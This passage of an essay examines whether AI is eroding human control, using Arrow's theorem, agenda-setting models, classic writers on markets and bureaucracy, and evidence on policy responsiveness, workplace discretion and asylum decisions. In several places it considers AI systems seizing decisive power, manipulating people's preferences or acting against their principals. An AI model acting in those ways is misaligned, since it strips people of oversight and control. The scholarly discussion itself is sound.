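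One standard proof shows that every decisive coalition of two or more members contains a smaller decisive coalition. By the third condition, everybody together is a decisive coalition. Suppose we split any decisive coalition of two or more members into two parts. The first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everybody outside the coalition ranks them C, A, B. These are the rankings from the voting cycle.

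The whole coalition prefers B to C, so the group must put B above C. If the group also puts A above C, the first part has prevailed against everyone else on that pair, since nobody outside it prefers A to C. If the group does not put A above C, it must put B above A to be consistent, and only the second part wants that. Either way, one part has prevailed against everyone else on one pair of options. A further step in the proof shows that a part with this power over one pair must have it over every pair. One of the two parts is therefore decisive, and the same argument can be repeated on it until only one person is left.

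Arrow's dictator is therefore a single minimal coalition with one member, and so would be an AI system that alone decided every question. The end state, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for everything, is broader because that coalition may have several members. If a board requires unanimity for every decision, including a decision to keep things as they are, its only minimal coalition is the full board. Such a board meets the condition, but every director has a veto, and hardly anyone would say that the directors had lost control.

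People can also lose all control without reaching the end state. A board of five AI systems under majority rule has 10 minimal coalitions of three, the same number as a board of five people. The number of coalitions is therefore a poor guide to human control without checking which members are human.

Arrow's theorem describes which rules can meet all four conditions at once. It does not predict that institutions will move towards dictatorship, and real institutions avoid its conclusion by breaking at least one condition. Majority voting breaks the second, as the voting cycle shows. Commentators have also doubted that the conditions are as harmless as they look, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

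Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as irreversible. Boudreaux gave RAND several reasons: the AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex. Only the first of these follows from who belongs to the decisive coalition. An absolute monarch was also, on paper, a single minimal coalition decisive for everything, yet monarchies have fallen. Monarchs needed people to carry out their orders, and we cannot tell from counting coalitions whether AI systems would need them too.

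### Applying the model to older institutions

Agenda control is much older than AI. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied committees that choose by majority vote between policies that differ in more than one respect, such as how much to tax and how to spend the money. Usually no policy beats all the others. McKelvey proved that whoever controls the agenda can then lead the committee from any starting point to practically any result through a series of votes, provided the members vote for the option they prefer in each round.

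Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much power a person gains by being the only one who can make proposals. Suppose three voters are deciding on a school budget and would ideally spend £80,000, £100,000 and £130,000. If they reject the official proposal, the budget stays at £60,000. Each voter supports a proposal if it is closer to her ideal than £60,000 is. The voter who wants £100,000 will therefore accept any budget between £60,000 and £140,000, and so will the voter who wants £130,000. An official who wants as large a budget as possible can propose £139,000 and win two votes to one. If anyone could propose amendments, the budget would settle at £100,000, because a majority prefers that figure to any other.

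The official gains even more power if the alternative is worse. If rejection would cut the budget to £20,000, the same two voters would accept £179,000. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models voters in much the same way. In its simplest version, they support a proposal closer to their ideal than the status quo, and a mediator looks for proposals people can agree on. An AI mediator might use its position only to find a fair compromise, but like the school official, it could often choose between several proposals that would all pass.

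Public agencies can also protect their choices from the people who formally oversee them. *Executive policymaking coalitions, veto activation and collective action* (2025) examines dozens of US agencies over twenty-four years and finds that they make policy together when this helps them exploit weaknesses in Congress, where committees leave oversight to one another and gridlock makes it hard to pass new laws. Congress keeps the formal authority to overturn the agencies' policies but often can't assemble a coalition to do it.

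These cases support the continuity view, because many older institutions would also score poorly under the model. Such arrangements may even be useful. *Connecting Arrow's Possibility Theorem with Public Choice Theory* (1999) proposes that the sometimes unsavoury procedures of real politics all break at least one of Arrow's conditions, and that this helps democracies reach stable decisions without a dictator. If committee members could reopen every question, they might go round the cycle of A, B and C indefinitely. They may reasonably prefer a chair who stops it, even though the chair gains power over the result.

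However, the erosion view can hold even if people never had full control. If an AI system takes over a human committee chair's role and powers, the number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, but their membership changes. This is a loss to someone who cares about whether people hold power, but makes little difference to someone who cares mainly about how power is distributed. The model can measure both kinds of change between two dates, but it doesn't determine which matters more or which earlier date to start from.

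### What a count of coalitions leaves out

A count of coalitions doesn't measure how important each decision is. A board might keep all 10 of its human coalitions for choosing the office furniture and give an AI system sole power over redundancies. Arrow's framework has a related limitation, because a ranking shows that someone prefers A to B but not how much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that good social decisions require more information than rankings contain. Similarly, an observer judging how much control people have lost would also need to know how important each decision is.

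It also leaves out understanding. Five directors can have every vote and still be unable to tell why an AI forecast recommends closing a factory, or whether last year's closure did any good. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead says that people can lose control when they cannot set or change goals, or when the control loop fails. A control loop is the cycle of checking results against a goal and correcting what went wrong. Under this approach, the directors could lose effective control because they no longer receive reports they can understand, even if the board's members and voting rules stay the same.

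Influence over preferences is another problem, because the theory takes the members' rankings as given. In the voting cycle, suppose a recommendation system persuades the third voter to rank A above C, making her order A, C, B. Now A beats both B and C by two votes to one and wins whatever the order of the votes. Whoever controls the recommendation system has gained as much as a chair could have by setting the agenda, yet the decisive coalitions are unchanged and still consist only of humans. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, raises a similar difficulty for proposals to match AI systems' values to those of society. Someone could manipulate society's values first, and AI systems that faithfully followed those values would then be biased too.

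People have some resistance to influence from machines. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment on groups containing both people and AI agents, in which participants rated how willing they were to adopt their partner's wording on a scale from 1 to 5. They were less willing if they thought the partner was an AI, with an estimated effect of −0.463 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.671 to −0.254). But they were more willing to adopt wording that was close to what the group already used. This suggests that an AI agent could overcome some of the resistance by staying close to the majority, although adopting someone's wording is a much smaller change than changing one's politics.

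Finally, the three metrics do not distinguish an AI system that does what its principal (the person it acts for) wants from one that doesn't. If two directors are too busy to attend and AI systems cast exactly the votes they would have cast, the directors have lost very little. But the composition of the coalitions is the same as if the two systems had served a competitor. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* argues that AI could increase people's control over policy by helping them vote on many more ballot initiatives, perhaps hundreds at a time. A metric that counted each proxy as an AI decider would show a large loss of human control, while one that counted only the human principals would show a gain. Which is right depends on whether the proxies vote as their principals would have wanted.

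*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) offers a way to examine part of this question. It treats a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into a decision, rather than as another member of the group. Researchers can then test the system against conditions like those Arrow applied to voting rules, such as never choosing an option when everyone affected prefers another. A system that passed would still have to receive people's real preferences, and somebody would have to decide whose preferences count.

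## Were earlier societies already run by systems nobody understood?

The continuity view is older than AI. In the first half of the twentieth century, writers on markets, bureaucracies and democracy described systems that no one fully understood or directed. Later writers have extended those descriptions to AI.

### Hayek on prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a factory manager knows which of her machines is idle this week. Such knowledge is local and changes daily, and most of it is lost when officials combine it into statistics. Hayek therefore doubted that a central planner could ever collect enough of it.

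His example was tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a soup maker pays 10p for a can and could buy a glass jar for 12p. When the rising price of tin pushes the can up to 13p, she switches to jars. This leaves more tin for firms that have no good substitute. If enough soup makers switch, glass becomes more expensive too, and other firms start using less of it. Thousands of people adjust, and hardly any of them know why tin became scarcer. They only need to know how scarce it is compared with the alternatives, and they can tell that from the price.

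The soup maker has some effective control. She chooses her packaging and can go back to cans next month. But she may never learn why tin became expensive, and she has no one to appeal to about it. No one decided how much tin the world should save, either. Hayek thought this was a strength of the system. He wrote that people had stumbled on it without understanding it, and that those it guides usually don't know why they do what they do. He thought conscious direction of the whole would make things worse, because the aim was to use more knowledge than one mind could hold.

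His essay supports the continuity view, but he valued the price system partly because it lets individuals choose their own pursuits and use their own knowledge. If AI systems did nearly all the buying, selling and producing, prices might remain just as informative, but people might have few such choices left.

### Weber on officials

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, gave the classic account of bureaucracy. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises his model as a hierarchy of trained and disciplined officials who follow rules, treat people impersonally and hold their posts on merit. Weber's *Economy and Society* (1922) also describes how regular disciplinary procedures protect officials from the whims of their superiors.

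These features make officials hard to command. A politician who has run a ministry for a year depends on people who have spent decades with its rules and files. Weber compared the politician to a dilettante facing an expert, and noted that bureaucracies increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. He also thought a fully established bureaucracy was among the hardest social structures to destroy. On this account, ministers a century ago had formal authority but little effective control.

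However, Weber's account gives weaker support to the claim that nobody understood these systems. Officials understood their own part well, and their power came from that knowledge. Rules also made their decisions more predictable than those of a lord who could do as he liked. An official's rulebook, like the bank's published scorecard, left people less room to plead but made it easier to work out why a request had failed.

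### Lippmann on the public

In *The Phantom Public*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row. The citizen knows that taxes and wars affect him, but he can't follow what is going on or who is responsible. Lippmann followed public affairs for a living, yet he admitted that he couldn't keep up either and had never met anyone who could, including presidents and professors of political science.

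Part of his evidence was that many people didn't vote. About 1.4 million people were eligible to vote in Chicago's mayoral election of 1923, but only 723,000 did. Researchers interviewed thousands of those who stayed away, and around 30 per cent reported a serious obstacle, such as illness, while about a quarter said they weren't interested. Turnout is a poor measure of understanding, though, because people can vote without understanding the issues or abstain for good reasons.

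Lippmann's argument about time is stronger. Railways published their accounts, but only a few executives, bankers, regulators and shippers' representatives read them. Everyone else was busy with other things, and publishing more would not have given them more time to read. For the same reason, he expected little from civics lessons or from extra elections, which would require busy people to form even more opinions.

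He concluded that the public does not govern. It occasionally supports or opposes the people who do, usually in a crisis. But he thought this mattered. If an official or employer acts arbitrarily, the public can side against them and force them to negotiate, even if it knows little about the details of the dispute. For this to work, somebody else has to challenge them first, and there have to be clear signs of who is following a workable rule.

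Lippmann also wrote that people's private choices, such as what a farmer plants or which job a mechanic takes, add up to "the government of society". In the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, AI takes over these choices, among others. Lippmann denied that the public had ever been in charge, but AI could weaken both kinds of influence that he said it did have.

Others, including the philosopher John Dewey, thought he was too pessimistic about what citizens could do. A chapter title in Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), "The Eclipse of the Public", suggests that the public's weakness could be temporary. Dewey thought the difficulty lay more in forming a community than in a lack of information, and that a democratic community could overcome ignorance and narrow self-interest. If he was right, the weak public of the 1920s is a poor guide to how much control people can have.

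### Markets, bureaucracies and machines as relatives

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, compares AI with two older institutions in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He treats all three as inventions for handling more information than one mind can. They reduce the world to a narrow format, such as prices, boxes on a form or digital data, and then find patterns in it. They also fail in similar ways. A tax office may make a bad decision about someone whose circumstances don't fit the form, for much the same reason that a model might.

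Danzig was writing before ChatGPT, and many more people would now dispute his claim that only humans have insight into causes. His comparison of the three systems doesn't depend on that claim, because people and bureaucracies can be opaque to each other however well the bureaucracies' members reason.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi brought a similar idea to a wider audience in *The Economist*. Their essay, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), is named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebels against its makers. Internet users had adopted the monster as a picture of the large language model behind a friendly chatbot. Farrell and Shalizi replied that markets and bureaucracies are much older systems of a similar kind.

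In a longer version of the argument, *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) added democracy to the comparison. A price, an administrative category and an opinion poll each condense the circumstances or views of many people, losing detail. A language model does something similar with an enormous body of text. Farrell also takes from Shalizi the idea that the real "Singularity" began about two centuries ago, when people first came to depend on vast impersonal systems. Some technologists use the term for a future they fear, in which machines surpass people and perhaps replace them.

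Their fuller account, *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), calls any simplified picture of a complicated reality a coarse-graining, and asks which details it leaves out and who gains from the omission. One example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix the grades. Suppose, with invented figures, that first-grade wheat could contain up to 2 per cent dirt and sold for $1.00 a bushel, while second-grade wheat sold for 90 cents. An owner could buy 1,000 bushels with 1 per cent dirt and 1,000 with 3 per cent, mix them, and sell all 2,000 as first grade. He would make an extra $100, and the farmers who sold him the dirtier wheat would get none of it.

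The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to struggle even more with AI, since the categories a model uses internally may not match any human concept.

These writers make three claims that are easy to confuse: that people have long lived under systems they didn't understand, that nobody ever steered society as a whole, and that AI matters mainly through the markets and bureaucracies that use it. Each could be true without the others. For example, the people tried by a secret court can't see how it works, but its judges steer it. Drivers in a traffic jam know how it formed, even though none of them chose it.

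### Opacity is old

If earlier societies also relied on decisions nobody could explain, then opacity by itself doesn't show that people have lost control to AI. If we have lost control of lending because nobody can explain a model's refusals, then we had already lost it when branch managers couldn't explain theirs. But we can't infer from this how much opacity there is now, whom it affects or what they can do about it.

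Danzig thinks opacity matters more in some roles than in others. A driver doesn't need to know how an automatic gearbox works. A person misclassified by a tax office or a telephone menu mostly resents being misunderstood, and cares less about how the system works. A military officer who has to combine a machine's warning with his own judgment needs to know where the machine is weak. Danzig calls opacity "a powerful enemy of oversight" for regulators and designers, who need to know much more because they have to find faults that everyone else misses.

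This makes people's long tolerance of opaque systems less reassuring. Drivers can ignore the gearbox because engineers and inspectors attend to it. Most people may therefore accept opaque systems because they trust that somebody else is in control, and they can keep trusting after that control is gone.

The best reply is that overseers can manage a system without understanding its inner workings. An employer can't see into a new clerk's mind, but she can check his work and adjust his responsibilities according to how well he does. Danzig recommends treating AI the same way, reviewing it constantly once it is in service and giving it powers that people can withdraw. This could preserve much effective control over opaque systems, as long as mistakes are detectable and someone has the time and authority to act on them.

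The reasons for a decision may be harder to trace with AI, however. Farrell concedes that one can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision and make a reasonable guess at why officials made it. To do the same for a language model, an investigator would have to trace biases through its training text, its billions of calculations and its later adjustments. Older institutions could still have been opaque, whether or not differences like this one invalidate the comparison with AI.

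### Nobody ever steered the whole

Hayek and Lippmann together make a good case that no ruler or public ever directed society as a whole, at least in large modern societies. If they are right, AI can't take that power from rulers or the public, and it would be unfair to reject AI for falling short of a standard that no parliament or planning board has met.

But people can influence a system without steering it. Suppose voters in some country never chose the government's policies, but each decade they stopped 10 of the 100 they disliked most. If officials then hand most of their work to AI and voters can stop only one a decade, voters have lost nine-tenths of that influence, even though they never steered the country. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues needs only partial influence of this kind, so it does not depend on anyone ever having been in charge.

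The continuity view usually overlooks the possibility that AI could remove a protection people had in the past. Nobody could steer society as a whole, so nobody could command everyone in it. Farrell and Shalizi describe how a government could use language models to combine paperwork from a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida and national records held near Washington. Enthusiasts hope this will help the state serve its citizens, while sceptics fear for freedoms that exist only because the state can't put together everything it knows. If the sceptics are right, citizens would lose control to their rulers.

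Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy equipped with language models will be less controllable than critics fear and proponents hope. Chinese leaders have long judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders ask a language model for reports instead, the officials can slant the documents it processes. Leaders also have conflicting goals, such as winning a war and supplying civilians, and no program can calculate the right balance between them.

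### AI matters mainly through the institutions that use it

Danzig expected the most immediate concerns about machine intelligence to come from how bureaucracies and markets use it. If he is right, people worried about losing control should look first at banks, platforms and ministries. This has a practical advantage because these institutions, unlike a model, have owners, directors and legal duties.

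However, this helps us locate the effects of AI but not estimate their size. Danzig says that machines amplify the powers of bureaucracies and markets. By his figures, machines already initiated about three-quarters of American stock trades. People took centuries to develop controls over markets and bureaucracies, he points out, and he expects AI to leave much less time. He also complains that society spends heavily on developing the technology, far less on training its users and even less on training its regulators. Citing him to show that AI is nothing new would leave out his forecast that adjusting to it will be even more disorienting than adjusting to markets was.

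Gradual disempowerment also happens mainly through firms and governments, so this claim does little to distinguish the two views. They differ over what happens to an institution when machines replace the people inside it. Hayek's market ran on the local knowledge of shippers and managers, and Weber's bureaucracy ran on trained officials. If AI supplies the knowledge and does the officials' work, we might still call the result a market or a bureaucracy, but there is no full historical example of one that needed people so little.

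The claim may also stop being true. If AI systems often acted outside the instructions of any firm or agency, watching the institutions that deploy them would no longer be enough. Danzig wrote about present systems and mostly set aside superintelligent machines, and Farrell and Shalizi regard most predictions about such machines as myth.

### Continuity as a reason to worry

Harm caused by AI would be no more acceptable because earlier systems had caused similar harm. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the size of harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi cite the famine to show what may happen when a state's information leaves out unwelcome facts. They fear that such facts might also go missing if officials relied on AI models trained to avoid them.

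A defender of the continuity view could answer that the past still matters when people choose between alternatives. If local officials already falsify their figures, a model that is wrong half as often would be an improvement. This is a good argument for preferring the model to the officials, but not for tolerating the faults of either.

Danzig notes that people at first found markets and bureaucracies artificial and inhuman, and that these complaints faded with time. He expects the same to happen with AI once people are used to it. But complaints can fade because people have regained control or because they have forgotten what it was like to have it. One writer he quotes calls bureaucracy "the water in which we swim", which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The adjustment was also slow. Danzig cites the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who described the birth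 of the market system as an agony that lasted from the thirteenth century well into the nineteenth.

Someone can therefore accept all this history and still find it alarming. The claim that AI continues an old condition could mean that people have always had about as little control as they have now, or that their control has long been falling and still is. Suppose, for illustration, that people lose a tenth of their influence in each generation. Nobody sees much change in a lifetime, and children grow up thinking that the latest arrangement is normal. After ten generations, only about 35 per cent of the original influence is left, yet the eleventh generation could truthfully say that it lost no more than its parents did.

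Farrell provides much of the material for this position. In his account, people in earlier societies dealt mostly with people they knew. Then markets, bureaucracies and mass democracy made them subject to systems that no individual could understand. He quotes Shalizi's 2012 remark that markets and bureaucracies have "an implacable drive" to expand. But he thinks these systems are extraordinarily useful as well as monstrous, and he can't imagine getting rid of them.

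The idea of a long decline also depends on people having had more control in the past, which Farrell's account doesn't establish. A medieval tenant knew who set his dues, but he couldn't vote his lord out and often couldn't leave. Although his world was easier to understand than a modern economy, understanding is only one part of effective control. During the same two centuries in which markets and bureaucracies grew too complex for anyone to understand, many people gained the vote for the first time. Society could therefore become more opaque while ordinary people gained more say in it.

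## How much control did people have before automation, and is the past the right standard?

Hayek, Weber and Lippmann described societies that nobody commanded, but they left open how much influence ordinary people had. Anyone who says that AI has reduced human control needs a pre-automation baseline, which is an estimate of how much control people had before they automated decisions. No single year marks that change. Banks used scorecards long before machine learning. Henseke, Davies and colleagues report in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that 94 per cent of workers in Britain used computers or automated equipment in 2024, but only 20 per cent used software incorporating AI. Researchers have measured parts of human control, but nobody has measured it as a whole.

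### Whose wishes became American policy

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected survey questions about 1,779 possible changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002. He estimated what share of people at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles supported each change, then checked whether it became law within four years. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), he and Benjamin Page combined these data with the positions of 43 interest groups. They concluded that policy followed the wishes of well-off people and organised interests, and that average citizens had little or no influence of their own. If they are right, most Americans already had almost no collective control over national policy before AI was widespread.

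Other political scientists soon disputed this, using the same data. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the well-off and people on middle incomes wanted the same thing more than 90 per cent of the time. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 proposals. The middle-income group got its way on 87 of these, or 47 per cent, and the well-off on the other 53 per cent, a difference too small to rule out chance.

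This is good evidence against rule by the well-off, but it doesn't show that the middle had much control. Wlezien told the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies that when the groups disagree, it is "still a coin flip" whether a policy passes. Two groups with equal influence would each win about half their disagreements, but the same might happen if neither group had any influence.

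The political scientist Peter Enns raised a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). Suppose 72 per cent of middle-income people want more money for schools and 52 per cent want a higher minimum wage, while among the well-off the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. The groups differ by 12 points on both proposals, but both prefer the school money, so a government that acts on the more popular proposal will choose schools whichever group it listens to. Enns found that proposals that were more popular with one group tended to be more popular with the other, even on the 18 per cent of questions where the groups' support differed by more than 10 points.

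Enns calls it coincidental representation when a group gets what it wants because a more influential group wants the same thing. This may explain why middle-income voters did not revolt, but it is a weak kind of control. If the more influential group changed its mind, the other would have little say. Gilens made a similar complaint in the title of his reply, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. He also argued that well-off people were twice as likely as middle-income people to get policies they strongly favoured. In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns answered that this claim rested on 5.1 per cent of the data, and that giving middle-income people the same success rate on those proposals would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

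A more serious problem is that the data may be unable to show whose wishes mattered. Gilens tried to separate the groups by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) argues that this step can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. The figures below are invented, and each row covers the same number of proposals.

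| Kind of proposal | Support among poorer people | Support among the well-off | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The well-off like it more | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The well-off like it more | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Poorer people like it more | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Poorer people like it more | 70% | 50% | 40% |

With all four rows combined, poorer people's support seems to make no difference. On average, 40 per cent of proposals became law whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of poorer people supported them. The share that became law rises from 30 to 40 to 50 per cent as support among the well-off rises, so the well-off seem powerful. But within each kind of proposal, the share that became law also rises with poorer people's support.

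Two explanations fit these figures exactly. Perhaps only the well-off influence policy, or perhaps both groups influence it equally and something else, such as business lobbying, adds 10 points to the chances of proposals the well-off like more. When Enns allowed for such a difference in the real data, his estimate of responsiveness to the well-off fell, and his estimate for the poorest group rose from about zero to roughly the same level. But his simulations showed that this correction can make both groups look influential even when only one is. He concludes that nobody can tell from these data which income group policy follows.

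Enns found firmer evidence of influence by the public as a whole. Proposals with more public support were more likely to become law, even after he accounted for what interest groups wanted. But people's wishes often had little practical effect, and even very popular changes usually failed. By Gilens's estimates, a proposal that 80 per cent of well-off people supported had about a 45 per cent chance of becoming law, compared with 18 per cent for one that 20 per cent of them supported.

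These data also exclude the people who may have had the most influence. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Billionaires could have dominated policy throughout the period without this research detecting it. The American public seems to have had some collective control before AI, shared it in unknown proportions with organised interests and the very rich, and found it easier to block changes than to obtain them.

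### Discretion at work

There is a longer record of individual control at work. Researchers have interviewed national samples of British workers eight times since 1986 for the Skills and Employment Survey. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, reports the latest results, from 2,824 employees interviewed at home, mostly in 2024. The interviewers asked how much influence people had over how hard they worked, which tasks they did, how they did them and what quality standards they worked to. The researchers averaged the four answers and counted people as having high discretion if the average came closest to "a great deal".

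The share of workers with high discretion fell sharply between 1992 and 2001, barely changed until 2012, then fell sharply again, from 44 per cent in 2012 to 34 per cent in 2024. Generative AI cannot have caused most of this decline, because ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. It might have contributed to the latest fall, but so might Covid, Brexit or changes in management, and the survey results don't separate their effects.

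These figures support both views. Workers were losing control long before chatbots, as the continuity view would suggest. But although they never had full control over their work, they did lose some of the control they had. The size of the loss depends on the years compared. Control barely changed between 2001 and 2012, but the loss is large if the comparison starts in 1992 or ends in 2024.

The measure also has limits. A worker can drop out of the high-discretion group and still report at least a fair amount of influence on every question. This happens if they used to answer "a great deal" to three questions and "a fair amount" to the fourth, and now answer "a great deal" to only one and "a fair amount" to the other three. Only 32 per cent of the people selected for the 2024 survey took part, although the researchers weighted the results to correct for some differences in response.

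Employers had meanwhile given workers more opportunities to speak. In 2024, 74 per cent of employees said that management held meetings where they could express their views about the organisation, but only 28 per cent thought they had much say in decisions that affected how they did their jobs. Gallie and colleagues describe a growing gap between opportunities to speak and influence over decisions. Counting consultation meetings would therefore have given the impression that employees were gaining influence, although they reported having less.

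### Asylum decisions before AI

People who worry about automated decisions often want a human official to decide instead. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) studied how human officials decided American asylum cases. Its data included 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, and decisions on appeal. It compared officials in the same office who had each handled many applicants from the same country.

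In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of asylum with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another. These were extremes, but half the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50 per cent above or below the court's average. If the average had been 40 per cent, for example, such a judge would have granted fewer than 20 per cent of applications or more than 60 per cent.

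Clerks often assigned cases at random, so differences between judges who each heard many cases are hard to explain by the strength of those cases. Applicants had a hearing and could appeal, but the most important moment might be when a clerk picked the judge, which they never saw. The legislature also had little control over the result, because judges applied its asylum law so differently that there were in effect many laws.

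Applicants had some control. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that legal representation was strongly associated with success, so an applicant may have improved her chances by finding a good lawyer. But the judge's gender and previous career were also associated with the outcome, and she couldn't change those.

Inconsistency is only one kind of failure, and removing it might make things worse. If every Miami judge had granted 5 per cent of Colombian applications, the court would have been consistent but might have sent many more people back to danger. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, cautioned against drastic responses to the inconsistency, according to Washington University in St. Louis's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. The study does show that having a human decide did not guarantee applicants or lawmakers much effective control.

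### People whom the baseline leaves out

Many people had far less control than these averages suggest, especially in the middle of the twentieth century. In parts of the American South, officials used literacy tests and other obstacles to keep Black citizens from voting, until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

The law also limited what people could own and borrow. Until 1948, American courts enforced private agreements that stopped Black families from buying homes in many neighbourhoods, and Congress did not pass a general ban on racial discrimination in housing until 1968. French wives needed their husbands' consent to open a bank account until 1965. The United States had no federal ban on refusing women credit because of their sex until 1974. If the woman who wanted a van had applied in 1955, the branch manager could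 have openly turned her down for being a woman, and understanding the decision would not have helped her.

Average influence can fall even as people who once had none gain some. Suppose, as a crude illustration, that 40 out of 100 adults once had two units of influence each and the rest had none. Later, all 100 have 0.7 units each. Total influence has fallen from 80 units to 70, but 60 people have more than before. One of the 40 could honestly remember the past as a time when people like him were in charge.

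This history counts against treating the 1950s as a period of general human control. But by the 1990s, people in these countries had removed most of these legal exclusions, so someone who holds the erosion view can use the 1990s as the baseline instead. On that view, some of the people who had waited longest for a vote or a fair hearing had them for only a generation before machines began to change what either could achieve.

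### Four standards for measuring a loss

Even a perfect record of the past would not settle whether it is the right standard. The simplest choice is to pick a past date and compare people's control then and now. Researchers can check this comparison against surveys, laws and court records, and it matches the ordinary meaning of losing something. However, the choice of date can often determine the answer, and many things besides AI will have changed since then. It also matters whose control was lost. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from people losing democratic control of it.

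Another possibility is to compare the present with what it would have been without AI. Bales makes this comparison when he defines the disenfranchisement of humanity as the loss of whatever influence "we would otherwise have" over the decisions that shape civilisation. He is concerned with AI systems that seize power, but the definition applies equally well to a gradual loss. A major advantage of this standard is that it separates the effects of AI from those of Covid or a new law. But nobody can observe the world without AI, so researchers have to estimate it from comparable places or groups that did not adopt the technology. The standard can also make a bad situation look acceptable. If British workers would have lost another 10 points of discretion anyway and AI merely became the means, the comparison would show no loss due to AI, even though the workers have less control than before.

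A third standard sets a minimum that everyone should have, whatever people had in the past. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers one in *Republicanism* (1997). He thinks a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices without having to take her interests into account, even if the other person never interferes. Pettit calls this condition domination. A slave with a kind master is dominated because he can do as he likes on most days, but only as long as the master stays kind.

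Someone can have power over others without dominating them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this, and the coach uses the power for their benefit, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. Similarly, people can delegate a decision to a machine without being dominated if they can hold whoever runs it to account and take the decision back.

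The best reason for using Pettit's minimum is that an official can't excuse arbitrary power by pointing out that his predecessors had it too. The same test applies to a caseworker, a bank or a company that owns an AI model. But people disagree about where the minimum lies, and a pass or fail result hides changes in degree, such as a fall from excellent control to barely adequate control. It is also unclear how to apply the minimum to a market or a network of AI systems that no person directs, since Pettit's theory is about power that somebody holds. Bales thinks future AI systems could themselves hold such power if people gave them control of crucial military and economic systems.

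Finally, someone might look at the direction of change instead of the level. People who disagree about how much control workers ought to have can still agree that the share of British employees with high discretion fell by 10 points between 2012 and 2024. A downward trend is also an early warning, which matters if people may later be unable to reverse the loss. But trends can mislead. If the decline continued at the same rate, the share would reach zero by about 2065. Hardly anyone would believe that forecast, and a similar one made in 2001 would have been wrong, because the decline stopped for a decade. It is also hard to tell how much AI has added to a trend that began before it.

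### A welfare claimant in 1955, 1995 and 2026

The four standards can lead to different conclusions about the same facts. In the following example, an American mother with two children and almost no income applies for cash assistance in each of three years. The laws are real, but the woman and the 2026 office are invented.

In 1955, caseworkers in some states could refuse a woman Aid to Dependent Children because they considered her home unsuitable or suspected that a man was living there. Federal law gave her a right to a hearing, but the state could stop her payments before it took place. If she was Black and lived in Mississippi, she probably couldn't vote against the people who ran the programme.

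By 1995 the Supreme Court had limited officials' power to refuse or stop welfare payments. In 1968 it struck down an Alabama rule that cut off aid to children whose mother had a relationship with a man, and in 1970 it required a hearing before a state stopped a family's payments. If a mother met the written conditions, the state had to pay.

In 1996 Congress replaced the programme, ended that guarantee and limited most families to five years of federally funded aid. By 2026 the invented office also uses a model to compare claimants' records for signs of undeclared income. The model flags her file, and a caseworker who has three minutes to review it approves a suspension.

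| | 1955 | 1995 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A caseworker who may judge her private life | A caseworker who applies written rules | A caseworker who approves a model's warning |
| Can she find out why? | Only if the caseworker tells her | Usually, from the rules and her file | A letter mentions a mismatch in her records |
| Can she contest it? | Yes, but her money may stop first | Yes, before her money stops | Yes, but nobody at the hearing can explain the warning |
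| Must the state pay if she qualifies? | Yes, but officials can find her home unsuitable | Yes | No |

In 2026, she has more control than in 1955 but less than in 1995, so whether she has gained or lost control depends on the year used for comparison. Unlike in 1955, she can vote, and caseworkers are less free to refuse her because of her private life.

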